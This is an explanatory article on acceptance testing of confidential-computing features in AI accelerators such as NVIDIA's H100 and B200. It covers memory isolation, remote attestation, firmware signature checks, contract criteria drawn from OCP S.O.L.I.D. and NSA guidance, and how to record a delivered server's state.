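# Acceptance testing of security features in AI accelerators: memory isolation, remote attestation and firmware signatures

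## What an acceptance test of accelerator security checks

Acceptance testing is the formal testing a buyer uses to decide whether to take a delivered product. For AI accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs that run AI computations inside a host computer, it can cover security as well as speed. Some makers claim that the host cannot read the chip's protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity and state to a remote party, and that it runs only firmware (the chip's low-level software) signed by the maker. An acceptance test checks those claims on the delivered machine before the buyer puts anything valuable on it.

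Accelerators often hold valuable model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. VentureBeat cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Encryption protects files on disk and in transit, but the accelerator needs the weights in plaintext to compute with them. Confidential computing techniques protect data during computation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces the first commercial version for GPUs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page now also lists Blackwell and Rubin GPUs.

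### The parts of the system

The host is the computer that holds the accelerator, together with its operating system, administrators and hypervisor, the program that divides one machine into several virtual ones. A tenant on an ordinary server has to trust all of these. Confidential computing does not assume they are trustworthy. In Gu and colleagues' threat model for NVIDIA's system, the attacker may control the boot firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor, and may have physical access to the machine.

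A confidential virtual machine runs on this untrusted host, but the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot access. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's confidential mode, which turns on isolation and encrypted transfers, requires a confidential virtual machine. That machine configures the accelerator and handles the data before the accelerator does, so an attacker who breaks into it also defeats the accelerator's protection.

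PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices, links the host to the accelerator and counts as untrusted. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA's own white paper, points out that PCIe bus analysers, which record everything that crosses the connector, are common in the industry.

The accelerator has its own memory, mounted in the same package as the computing units, and several small control processors that run firmware. On the H100, one of these processors boots first and checks the others' firmware, another manages the chip and negotiates encryption keys, and a third decrypts and verifies incoming data. In confidential mode, part of the accelerator's memory becomes protected, and a hardware firewall blocks the host from reaching it over PCIe.

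An acceptance test can easily overlook the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on most server motherboards. It has its own network connection, through which technicians control power, update firmware and read temperatures remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this as full access to everything in the server. They state that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs close every path from the controller to tenant data, leaving it only information about the card's health, and that confidential mode also disables the chip's debugging port. These claims come from the seller, and a buyer with access to the controller can test them.

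### The path of one model weight

Suppose the owner of a model keeps its weights encrypted on a disk in the host. Disks and network cards cannot reach the private memory of a confidential virtual machine, so the disk writes the encrypted weights to memory that the virtual machine shares with the host. Software inside the virtual machine then copies them into private memory and decrypts them there. A careful owner supplies the decryption key only after checking both the virtual machine and the accelerator.

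The H100 cannot reach that private memory either, so the weight has to leave it again. The accelerator's driver, running inside the virtual machine, encrypts the weight under a session key that it shares with the chip and writes the result to a staging buffer in ordinary shared memory (a "bounce buffer" in NVIDIA's documents). An engine in the accelerator fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks it for tampering, decrypts it and stores the plaintext in protected memory. The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, which provides both the encryption and the tamper check. With a compatible processor, firmware and driver, Blackwell GPUs can instead encrypt the link itself and do without the staging buffer, so a tester has to know which method the delivered system uses.

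*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the parties who can read weights on an unprotected system: the hypervisor, the host operating system, another tenant with enough privilege, or someone with physical access. The table compares the situation at each point on the path with what confidential mode is supposed to provide.

| Where the weight is | Who could read it with protection off | Who should be able to read it in confidential mode |
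|---|---|---|
| Encrypted disk | Holders of the disk key | Holders of the disk key |
| Virtual machine's memory | Hypervisor, host operating system, anyone with physical access | Software inside the confidential virtual machine |
| Staging buffer | The same parties | Holders of the session key; the host sees ciphertext |
| PCIe link | Anyone with a bus analyser | Holders of the session key |
| Accelerator memory | Host administrators, through memory windows that PCIe opens | The accelerator's firmware and the owner's own workload |

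The location in the last row carries the most risk because the weight stays there in plaintext for as long as the model runs. Makers exclude some attacks on it from the protection they claim, such as opening the chip package and probing the wires. A large model is spread over several GPUs, so the path also includes the connections between them. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, when one virtual machine uses eight Hopper GPUs, the traffic between processor and GPU is encrypted, but the traffic between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection, is not. Blackwell GPUs encrypt both.

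### Hashes, signatures, certificates, nonces and SPDM

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one bit of the input gives a different value, and nobody can feasibly construct a second input that gives the same value. In this field, a measurement is a hash that the device records of its firmware or configuration. A remote party can compare these few dozen bytes with the maker's reference values, which are the measurements published as correct, without handling the firmware itself.

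A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed the data and that the data has not changed since. An accelerator's maker signs the firmware, and the chip checks that signature. The chip also signs statements about itself, which an outside party checks. A valid signature shows who signed the code but is no evidence that the code is free of flaws.

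The outside party still needs to know whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to an owner. In a certificate chain, each certificate's key signs the next certificate, starting from a root certificate that the outside party already trusts. On the H100, the chain runs from NVIDIA's root through certificates for the chip model and the manufacturing step to one for the individual chip, and ends at the key that signs the chip's reports. The maker can revoke a certificate, so the outside party must also check that none in the chain has been revoked.

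A signed statement can be genuine but out of date, so the checker sends a nonce, a fresh random number, with its request. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft, explains that the device includes the nonce in what it signs to show that it produced the evidence for this request. If an attacker replays an answer recorded earlier, the checker can reject it because it contains the wrong nonce.

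The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) from DMTF, an association of hardware and software companies, defines the standard messages that combine these pieces. The requester, which asks the questions, and the responder, which answers them, first agree on a version and algorithms. The requester can then fetch the certificate chain, send a challenge for the device to sign, ask for measurements and agree on session keys for an encrypted channel. On the H100, the driver in the confidential virtual machine is the requester, and every key that protects data on the way to the chip derives from the secret this exchange produces.

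A buyer can't assume that a device that "supports SPDM" offers signed challenges, measurements or key exchange, because the specification makes these optional. It does require a responder to answer requests for its version, capabilities and algorithms. Versions also differ: in March 2026, DMTF announced that ISO and IEC had adopted SPDM 1.3.1 as ISO/IEC 25706:2026, but DMTF had already published version 1.4.0 in May 2025.

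### How the three claims depend on each other

An acceptance test first checks firmware signatures. When the accelerator starts, code fixed in the hardware checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which checks the next, and so on. The fixed hardware and code are the root of trust, because nothing runs earlier that could check them. Gu and colleagues found that part of the H100's firmware comes bundled with the driver, which places it in unprotected system memory before the chip loads it. A hostile host could edit it there, but the chip's signature check keeps the edited copy from running.

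In remote attestation, the device gathers its measurements into a report and signs it. A verifier, which may be software in the virtual machine or an outside service, then checks the report and gives a verdict. Firmware helps produce the report, so a chip running altered firmware could return the measurements of a good version. Attestation therefore relies on signature checking at boot. NVIDIA adds a second barrier by deriving the key that signs the report partly from the firmware's measurements, so different firmware gets a different key.

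A chip that runs only signed firmware still needs an attestation report, which tells the owner which firmware version is running and in which configuration. The signature check can accept an older version with known flaws, since the maker signed that one too, and correctly signed firmware can run with confidential mode switched off. NVIDIA also offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption but reopens performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what the chip is doing. Someone has to act on the report, and IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* gives that role to the "relying party", for example a server that holds the decryption key for the weights. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, states that a verifier does nothing for security if it only logs its results where nobody looks.

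Isolation comes last because firmware sets aside the protected memory and the hardware then enforces the boundary. A successful isolation test therefore holds only for the firmware and settings named in the attestation report that accompanied it. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that users can expect confidentiality only from attested hardware. But a genuine chip with signed firmware and a correct attestation report can still leak memory through a design flaw, so a buyer learns little about isolation from testing firmware signatures and attestation.

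A buyer may not be able to see all of this from outside. Gu and colleagues could not determine which control processor on the H100 sets up confidential mode, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and another in its patents. They concluded that the answer doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. Acceptance tests should therefore check behaviour at that boundary, such as what the host can read and which firmware the chip will load.

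Other makers' chips may not follow the same scheme. *SoK*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, surveys 51 designs for protected accelerators, including GPUs, neural processors and reconfigurable chips. It finds that 42 rely heavily on the processor's protections and only 12 have released source code. Most of the attestation schemes lack some of the support needed for a correct result. Many of the 51 are research designs that are not for sale, so the findings are weak evidence about commercial products, but they are a good reason to ask any maker how its three claims fit together.

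### What sets acceptance testing apart

*Guide to Software Acceptance* (Wallace and Cherniavsky, 1990), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the classic definition of acceptance testing as formal testing to determine whether a system satisfies its acceptance criteria, so that the buyer can decide whether to accept it. IEEE's *Acceptance Testing* overview extends the idea to hardware and notes that the result often has contractual force. It does in US federal purchasing, where *46.101 Definitions* treats acceptance of goods as the act by which the government assumes ownership. Wallace and Cherniavsky warn that the test at delivery is usually the buyer's last chance to seek redress, and they urge buyers to get involved early in development. Few buyers of a mass-produced chip can do that, so they depend more on the test at delivery.

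To certify a product model, a laboratory examines samples against a published standard. Its certificate covers that design in the versions tested. Unlike an acceptance test, it cannot show that a delivered unit is genuine, runs the certified firmware or has the right settings.

An acceptance test works through a fixed list of checks and ends in a verdict, whereas penetration testing is an open-ended search for flaws. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* describes assessors who try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features. An acceptance test borrows some of their techniques, especially in negative tests, which present something invalid and pass only if the system refuses it. The study by Gu and colleagues was closer to penetration testing, since they instrumented drivers and observed what leaked without setting a pass criterion.

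Monitoring in service repeats some of these checks after acceptance because firmware, settings and known flaws change. NIST's *Test* entry, drawn from its guide to continuous monitoring, refers to the effectiveness of controls "over time".

Ordinary commissioning is no substitute for any of these checks, because a workload can run well in confidential mode on a machine whose isolation nobody has tried to break. Asad and Grunseid ran language models on eight Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode and measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3 per cent in well-configured systems. They state that they audited no security property and took the guarantee as given.

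### Who runs the tests

The owner can test the most, because the owner controls the host and can act as an attacker. They can log in as administrator and try to read protected memory, try to get in through the management controller, or offer the chip altered firmware. Owners are also harmed by a wrong result, whether it is a false pass or a false failure. The Trusted Computing Group notes that one bad attestation signal can lead to working hardware worth millions being rejected.

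A cloud customer normally receives only the confidential virtual machine. The customer can request an attestation report from inside it, check the report and confirm that the software rejects a bad one, but cannot test attacks from the host, which belongs to the provider. The number of customers in this position is growing. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* names 11 cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's technology, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. According to the Trusted Computing Group, providers can usefully show customers the device's maker, serial number and software version, though a software hash alone means little until someone ties it to an audit of the code.

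The systems under test are also getting larger. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack, and an NVIDIA session at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) discussed the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system. Few buyers have the staff to test such a system. Outside laboratories can run the tests for them, and the Trusted Computing Group favours a single vetted software audit that many cloud customers can rely on. Wallace and Cherniavsky allow such delegation, provided the buyer remains responsible for the decision to accept.

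## Turning security claims into pass and fail criteria

The buyer has to decide what counts as a pass before testing begins, whoever runs the tests. A sales claim such as "memory is isolated" does not specify who is shut out, what that person may try or which part of the memory is covered. Two engineers could test it differently and reach opposite but defensible verdicts. A usable criterion specifies an attacker with stated access, an action, the result that counts as a pass, and the evidence the tester keeps so the supplier can check the finding.

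### From a claim to a criterion

In NVIDIA's documentation, Nertney and Mandakolathur's first goal is that the host must not read any application code or data in the virtual machine. For a first test, the buyer can narrow "the host" to an administrator who controls the operating system and hypervisor but has no physical tools. A workload in the confidential virtual machine fills the accelerator's memory with copies of a random marker. The administrator then reads every memory window that the accelerator opens over PCIe and searches the output for the marker. If the marker is 16 random bytes, the chance of an accidental match at any one position is 1 in 2^128. An 80-gigabyte memory has about 2^36 positions, so the chance of a false alarm across the search is about 1 in 2^92.

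The pass criterion should be that the marker appears in nothing the host reads. Requiring that the host can read nothing from the card would fail a sound product, because an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode also has an unprotected memory region that outsiders may read, and the host can see ciphertext in the staging buffer by design. The criterion should also require that the marker does appear when the same test is run with protection off. Without this control, an empty result may only mean that the tool searched the wrong place.

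The attestation claim "the chip can prove its identity and state" requires the verifier to accept valid reports and reject invalid ones. A test that checked only acceptance would pass a verifier that accepts every report. The attacker in this test is the host, which carries messages between the chip and the verifier and can swap them. The tester requests a report with a fresh nonce, then sends a second request with a new nonce and has the host answer it with the first report. The verifier must accept the first answer and reject the second, and the server that holds the decryption key must release it after the acceptance and withhold it after the rejection.

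The pass criterion should be based on the verifier's verdict because other signs can mislead. According to NVIDIA's release notes for its version 580 drivers (2025), a GPU in full confidential mode accepts no work until software sets a "ready" flag, normally after attestation. In developer mode the flag is already on, although attestation fails, so a tester who checked only the flag would pass a chip in the wrong mode.

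The firmware claim is the easiest to state. NVIDIA's earlier white paper on the H100 says that NVIDIA writes and signs all firmware on the GPU and that the firmware is verified before it runs. The attacker is again the host's administrator, who changes one byte of a valid image and sends it to the chip. An error message from the update tool is not enough for a pass, because the tool runs on the host and may have rejected the file before it reached the chip. The tester has to get the image to the chip's own check, then restart and confirm that the measurements have not changed.

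| Claim | Attacker | Action | Result that counts as a pass | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host cannot read protected memory | Administrator of the host and hypervisor, without physical tools | Reads all exposed memory windows while a workload holds a random marker in protected memory | The marker appears nowhere in the output, but does appear in the control run | Marker, full output of both runs, search program, attestation report from the same session |
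| The chip can prove its identity and state | Host that can store and replace messages | Answers a new request with an old report | The verifier accepts the fresh report, with the agreed firmware version and confidential mode on, and refuses the old one; the key server withholds the key | Both reports, nonces, certificate chain, reference values, verifier version, key server's log |
| The chip runs only the maker's signed firmware | Administrator with access to firmware files and the update tool | Offers a valid image with one byte changed | The chip refuses the image and shows the same measurements after a restart | Hashes of both images, device and tool logs, attestation reports from before and after |

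Each row should allow a third outcome, "inconclusive". If the machine crashes halfway through the memory read, the tester has learned little about isolation. The buyer and supplier should agree in advance how many times to repeat such a test, and who pays if it never finishes.

### The OCP baseline

A buyer can borrow part of the wording for its criteria from S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), a public list of security requirements. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, released version 1.0 in January 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that also promotes a commercial review service, sets out which requirements apply to which products. Nine categories apply to every device: general, business processes, hardware, software, firmware,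 operating systems, cryptography, CPU and PCIe. Accelerators must also meet the requirements for system memory and the root of trust, and a standalone accelerator system must also meet those for platforms.

Some entries in *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) need little work to become criteria. FW002 requires a root of trust to measure everything that affects security, including the configuration and whether debugging is on. The device must supply these measurements over SPDM and answer signed challenges, both of which the SPDM standard leaves optional. FW002 also requires SPDM 1.5 or later, to support algorithms that resist quantum computers. Version 1.5 is newer than DMTF's May 2025 release, so buyers should ask whether the chip on offer can meet this requirement before copying it.

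For firmware, S.O.L.I.D. requires signature checks before loading, and FW003 adds protection against rollback, the installation of an older signed version with known flaws. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that rollback from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". That may mean that the chip rejects the older image, or only that NVIDIA will not help a customer who installs it. FW003 requires the chip to reject it, and the contract should too. For leftover data, PCIE003 requires that after a function-level reset, which resets one device without restarting the machine, the device has erased everything except its persistent settings.

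S.O.L.I.D. is weakest on isolation. GEN002 requires that operators can configure shared accelerators so that data does not leak between users, but it does not mention the host's administrator, the attacker in the first row of the table. MEM002 requires encrypted system memory and gives Intel's and AMD's processor features as examples, but does not specify whether memory inside an accelerator's package counts as system memory. A buyer who writes only "must comply with S.O.L.I.D." has no clear criterion for isolation from the host.

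Hummel also describes the requirements as practical guidance rather than definite specifications, asks vendors to follow their spirit, and accepts that a product may have known vulnerabilities if the buyer can contain them. This works for a design team that talks to its customers during development. But in a dispute over a delivery, a supplier could argue about nearly every line, so the buyer should turn each borrowed requirement into a row that states an attacker, an action and a result.

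### The NSA clause and what accelerators need in addition

Unlike S.O.L.I.D., the US National Security Agency's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) specifies a consequence for failure. It recommends a contract clause under which every device must pass an acceptance test, and any device that fails is returned as defective. The receiving department runs an automated test, preferably on an isolated network in case the machine is compromised. The test checks that Secure Boot is on, so that the machine starts only signed software, and that the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, is active. It also compares the machine's components with its Platform Certificate, a signed parts list that the manufacturer creates during production. A reseller who changes the hardware must add a signed supplement.

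The clause needs little change for accelerators, but the guide's tests are for servers and personal computers and do not carry over. A parts list can show that the expected card is in the machine, and the TPM and Secure Boot cover the host's start-up, but none of these shows which firmware the accelerator runs or whether confidential mode is on. In 2023 NSA still listed SPDM as a future technology and suggested only that buyers prefer components that support it.

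An accelerator contract has to add the three rows above and state the exact firmware and driver versions they apply to. It also needs criteria for rollback, data left in memory and, where several accelerators work together, the links between them. A cloud customer has no device to return, so the closest equivalent is a right to refuse the machine and stop paying for it if it fails the tests that can run inside the virtual machine.

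### What NVIDIA promises for each generation

A criterion should match the product ordered, because NVIDIA's security promises vary by generation, product and driver release. The variation is clearest in the links between GPUs. According to NVIDIA's announcement of Protected PCIe, Hopper's eight-GPU mode, NVLink traffic is left unencrypted for performance. Confidentiality depends on assigning all eight GPUs and all four switches to one virtual machine, so that no other tenant uses the links. A Hopper criterion should require an attestation report for each of these twelve devices.

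"Blackwell encrypts NVLink" is a poor criterion without a driver version, because support for the feature came after the first hardware. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes limited each confidential virtual machine on the B200 to one GPU. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user could not get NVLink to appear in an eight-GPU confidential machine and learned that support would come in a later release. A user then confirmed that eight B200s worked with full encryption under driver 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists both the B200 and the B300 as supporting up to eight GPUs this way.

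Encrypting the links does not determine who controls the switches. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a B300 server on which several tenants can share the switches, each with a group of one, two, four or eight GPUs. The host runs the program that sets up these groups. A tenant can check the state of its own GPUs, but attestation does not cover the program, its configuration or the routing tables in the switches. To cover this gap, a criterion for a shared server needs to require either a test by the owner or a written commitment from the operator.

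Sources disagree on whether Blackwell encrypts the memory inside its package. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100 introduced such encryption, although its authors could not test the chip. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the memory of both Hopper and Blackwell as access-controlled plaintext, and Yin and Wang, citing Gu and colleagues, also describe it as firewalled but unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid refer in their introduction to weights staying encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what confidential mode encrypts on the B200 includes only PCIe transfers, the command channel and NVLink.

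NVIDIA's documents suggest, without quite stating, that the B200 holds data in its memory as plaintext. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes encryption on every path into and out of the GPU. One sentence mentions keys for "GPU memories", which could refer to stored data or to data in transit. NVIDIA's release notes provide stronger evidence. They state that traffic between the GPU and its memory chips is encrypted on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit outside the GPU package. The matching paragraph for the B200 has no such sentence. A buyer should assume that the B200 holds weights in plaintext behind access controls unless NVIDIA commits in writing to stronger protection.

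A test from the host cannot show whether the memory is encrypted, because a read that the firewall blocks looks the same either way. Speed is also weak evidence. Yin and Wang found that the B300 in confidential mode ran matrix multiplication at 99.8 per cent of normal speed and a memory test at 91 per cent, but a chip with dedicated encryption hardware could produce similar figures. The contract should therefore list "the host cannot read the memory" and "the memory is encrypted" as separate claims. The buyer can test the first, but the second requires a signed statement from the maker or a laboratory with physical access.

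Documents from the same month can also conflict. AES-GCM, the cipher on the PCIe path, becomes unsafe if a key stays in use for too long, so the software should replace keys periodically. The August 2025 white paper says NVIDIA's software does this automatically. The release notes from that month say key replacement does not yet work on Blackwell or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, and they advise restarting the virtual machine to get new keys in the eight-GPU mode. Where the two documents differ, the release notes for the delivered version are the better basis for a criterion.

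Public security claims for Rubin are broad and give little detail on how the protections work. NVIDIA's product page describes a single security domain that covers a whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, including its interconnects, and protects memory and register states. StorageReview reports that every bus carries encrypted data. An NVIDIA article on the Rubin GPU's architecture has one general sentence on security, about protecting data "at rest, in transit, and in use", and does not say whether the chip encrypts its on-package memory. A buyer of an early Rubin system should ask for a threat model and release notes before drafting any row of the table.

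| NVIDIA product | Accelerator memory | Link to the host | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Plaintext behind access controls | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Plaintext; one virtual machine gets all eight GPUs and the switches |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Access controls; encryption disputed and not clearly promised | Encrypted, through a staging buffer or on the link itself with compatible parts | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs with a recent driver |
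| Blackwell (RTX PRO 6000) | Encrypted traffic to external memory chips | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | No NVLink |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | Protection promised, method unstated | Encryption promised | Encryption promised across the rack |

### Other makers

There is much less evidence for other makers' accelerators. In 2025 *Confidential LLM Inference* called NVIDIA's the only protected accelerator then entering large-scale use. *GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, compares 14 designs for confidential computing on accelerators, including NVIDIA's and their own, but no commercial protection for AMD's Instinct, Google's TPU, AWS's Trainium or Intel's accelerators. These products may have protections that the comparison left out or that their makers have added since, so the buyer needs each maker's own statement for the exact model, in the same columns as the table above.

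SEV-SNP is a processor feature, so "AMD supports confidential computing" may be true of a server's processor, but a buyer can't assume it applies to the Instinct card beside it. Access is the obstacle to testing TPUs and Trainium chips, since Google and AWS mainly rent them out through their own clouds.

Dhar and colleagues, several of them at Huawei's research centre in Zurich, built their system on the company's Ascend 910A by modifying its firmware. It needs no confidential virtual machine. The chip removes the host's access to the relevant memory, decrypts the model and data, computes, and encrypts the results before restoring access. The prototype shows that an accelerator can do this, but it doesn't guarantee that an ordinary Ascend chip will. Huawei does publish acceptance-test notes for its Kunpeng server processors. Under these *Important Notes*, both parties should agree on the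 test items, and the contract between them takes precedence. The notes cover a security feature of the Kunpeng processor and contain no criterion for Ascend.

### Attacks that makers exclude

Nertney and Mandakolathur list the attacks that NVIDIA's confidential mode should withstand: software attacks, basic physical attacks, rollback of software or data, replay, and attacks on the cryptography. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. No chip can stop a hostile hypervisor from cutting the GPU's power or the tenant's network. Dhar and colleagues also exclude denial of service, as well as side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing or power use.

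There is no clear line between basic and sophisticated physical attacks. NVIDIA gives an interposer, a device inserted into a connection to record what crosses it, as an example of a basic attack, and its stated goal covers both PCIe and DDR, the processor's memory connection. But in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, Intel keeps interposer attacks on its processors' memory out of scope. A buyer of a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs therefore has conflicting statements about the memory connection, and the contract should specify which one applies.

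These exclusions limit what a buyer can do about a failed test. To reject a delivery, a buyer normally has to show that the goods differ from what the contract describes. If the contract describes the security features by reference to the maker's documents, it also includes the exclusions in those documents. Suppose a laboratory opens the GPU package and reads weights off the internal wires. The risk is real, but the maker never claimed that the product resists this attack, so the supplier can answer that the goods conform. The same holds if a malformed request hangs the chip without leaking data. The buyer may use such results to tighten physical security or choose another product next time, but needs a contract clause that covers the attack to get a refund.

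Buyers can write such clauses where a reasonable standard exists. Under S.O.L.I.D.'s GEN002, for example, operators must be able to stop one user from making a shared accelerator unusable for others. A contract that quotes this requirement, with a test and a pass condition, brings one form of denial of service back into scope. A supplier is less likely to agree to cover attacks that the maker has excluded from scope altogether.

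Even a failure inside the threat model may not entitle the buyer to reject the hardware. NVIDIA's white paper and release notes both carry a notice that they are not a warranty of any function or quality. In the same notice, NVIDIA makes the customer responsible for the necessary testing and objects to the customer's general terms of purchase. NVIDIA's own terms of sale apply unless representatives of both sides sign an individual agreement. An acceptance clause in the standard terms of a purchase order might therefore have no effect. Many buyers instead contract with a server maker or reseller, whose terms may differ. In either case, the criteria belong in an annex to a signed agreement. How far a court would enforce them depends on the governing law.

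### What to obtain before signing

Some tests are impossible without the maker's help, and the buyer has most leverage before the order is final. The request should cover the following:

- Test firmware images. A buyer can alter a valid image alone, but may need the maker for an older signed version or for one signed with a revoked key. The maker should also supply a recovery procedure, in case a test leaves the chip unable to start. S.O.L.I.D.'s FW005 requires one that works without physical access.
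- Documentation for the exact version on order, including the threat model, release notes, debugging interfaces and the memory windows that the chip exposes to the host. Without the last item, a tester cannot show that the isolation test covered everything.
- Reference values for that firmware and driver, and a way to use them. NVIDIA runs separate online services for verifying reports, publishing reference values and checking for revoked certificates. A buyer who follows NSA's advice to test on an isolated network has to ask how to obtain the same answers offline.
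- Licences. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* page points to licensing requirements for its confidential computing features. Without the right licence, the buyer may be unable to use the mode under test.
- Written permission to test, from the supplier, the maker and, in a cloud, the provider. It should name the intrusive steps, such as reading device memory from the host and loading altered firmware, and state that they do not void the warranty. It should also say how the buyer reports a flaw and when the buyer may tell others. S.O.L.I.D.'s BP002 requires the reverse as well: a timetable, agreed in advance, on which the vendor tells customers about known vulnerabilities.

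## Preparing the test system and recording the delivered state

The buyer should record the machine's condition on arrival, before changing anything, because ordinary preparation destroys evidence of that condition. A firmware update overwrites the version the supplier shipped, and changing an accelerator's security setting resets the chip. On Hopper GPUs, an update may also be irreversible because NVIDIA limits rollback. A buyer who updates first and then finds a fault will struggle to prove that the fault was present on delivery.

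### From delivery to the first test

Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, recommend keeping a new machine on a quarantine network until it passes. Their NIST practice guide covers laptops and servers, but a server with accelerators can start the same way:

1. Connect the server and its management controller to the quarantine network. Allow only the outside connections that a check needs, such as the maker's verification service, and log them.
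2. Inspect the machine before switching it on. Photograph the seals, labels and slots, compare the accelerators' serial numbers with the packing list, and look for any extra device between a card and its connector.
3. Start the server from the buyer's own system image. Diamond and colleagues booted many of their machines over the network into a temporary system that held the checking tools, so they did not have to rely on the delivered one.
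4. List every accelerator, switch, processor, drive and network card with its serial number and firmware version. Include the management controller's firmware.
5. Copy the management controller's event log, the boot logs, the start-up settings and any measurements that the machine can supply without a reset. Store the copies and their hashes on another computer.
6. Turn on confidential mode if it is off, request an attestation report under the delivered firmware, and save it.
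7. Install updates only now, if the contract specifies newer versions, and then repeat the inventory and the attestation report.

The attestation report comes late because of how NVIDIA's GPUs start up. In the set-up instructions in *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026), the administrator sets the mode and resets the GPU before anyone requests a report from inside a virtual machine. Even a simple query can disturb the chip slightly. Sample output in *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2024) shows the query tool waking a GPU from a low-power state.

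In its operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) advises against installing the GPU driver on the test server's host system, because a virtual machine cannot use a GPU that the host driver controls. Older versions of QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machines, also need twice as much host memory as the virtual machines receive. On Intel servers, the scripts in Nertney's 2026 guide create a virtual machine with the password 123456. A tester acting as the hostile host could log in with it and read the test data from inside the virtual machine, which would look like a failure of the chip. Nertney recommends changing the passwords after the first start.

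### Matching the machine to its platform certificate

A platform certificate is the manufacturer's signed list of the parts in one particular machine. It gives each component's type, maker and model, and can include serial numbers. The usual form refers to the certificate of the machine's TPM and has no key of its own.

The receiving department gets the certificate from the machine itself or from the manufacturer's website. It checks the signature back to the manufacturer's root certificate and confirms that the certificate refers to the machine's TPM. Software then compares the components present with the list. Diamond and colleagues advise getting the right certificate chain from the manufacturer, because a sound machine can fail the check without it.

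A mismatch may come from tampering, an unrecorded repair or the wrong certificate, so the department should ask the supplier to explain it before rejecting the machine. After an authorised repair, the owner can issue a delta certificate, a signed supplement that lists only what changed.

NIST built a working version of this process with Dell, HP Inc., Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Seagate. It covered creating certificates, checking machines on receipt and monitoring them in use. Machines from all the computer makers went through the same four steps, from obtaining the certificate to adding the machine to an inventory, though the tools differed by maker. Dell's server tool needs no network connection, which suits a quarantine network.

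The team also tried to make the checks fail. It gave Intel's tool the component file for a different machine and then a wrong platform certificate, and the tool rejected both. It simulated a component swap by changing the virtual hardware of a virtual machine, and the monitoring system detected the change. These tests show that the software detects when a machine does not match its component list, but they are weak evidence that it would catch a counterfeit part that reports the expected model and serial number. Diamond and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was not comprehensive and did not simulate an attack.

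For some of the laptops, the team used HIRS (Host Integrity at Runtime and Start-up), open-source software from the NSA. A program on the new machine sends its certificates, component details and start-up records to a server, which validates them. According to the project's page, *Attestation Certificate Authority (ACA) and TPM Provisioning*, the server can check that:

- the TPM's key comes from the original manufacturer
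- the components match the platform certificate by maker, model and serial number
- the hashes of the start-up firmware match the manufacturer's signed reference values
- nobody has altered start-up settings such as Secure Boot

The firmware check works only if the manufacturer supplies signed reference values for the device. The page describes HIRS as a prototype for testing and development, and support for version 2.0 of the platform certificate is still in development. A buyer can use HIRS to learn the process, but a supplier could reasonably dispute a rejection based on HIRS alone.

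### The accelerator's own certificate

NIST's project lists no accelerators among its hardware. A platform certificate could include an accelerator as a component, but comparing the delivered card with the certificate would rely on the model and serial number that the card reports. The firmware hashes in HIRS cover the host's start-up, not the accelerator's firmware.

Of the components in the project, the three Seagate hard drives are the most like an accelerator. Each drive carries its own certificates, signed under Seagate's root. Intel's tool sent the drive a challenge and checked the signed answer, then used a fresh nonce to request signed hashes of the drive's firmware. The team compared the hashes with values supplied for the demonstration, though ideally the manufacturer would publish them. Diamond and colleagues expected SPDM to bring similar checks to other components.

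Some accelerators can now prove their identity with a private key held in the chip. NVIDIA lists device attestation for its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin products. A counterfeit with a copied serial number would fail attestation because it lacks the genuine chip's private key. On receipt, the tester saves the chip's device certificate and records it next to the card's serial number, its slot and the server's serial number. The full check of the certificate chain is part of the attestation test.

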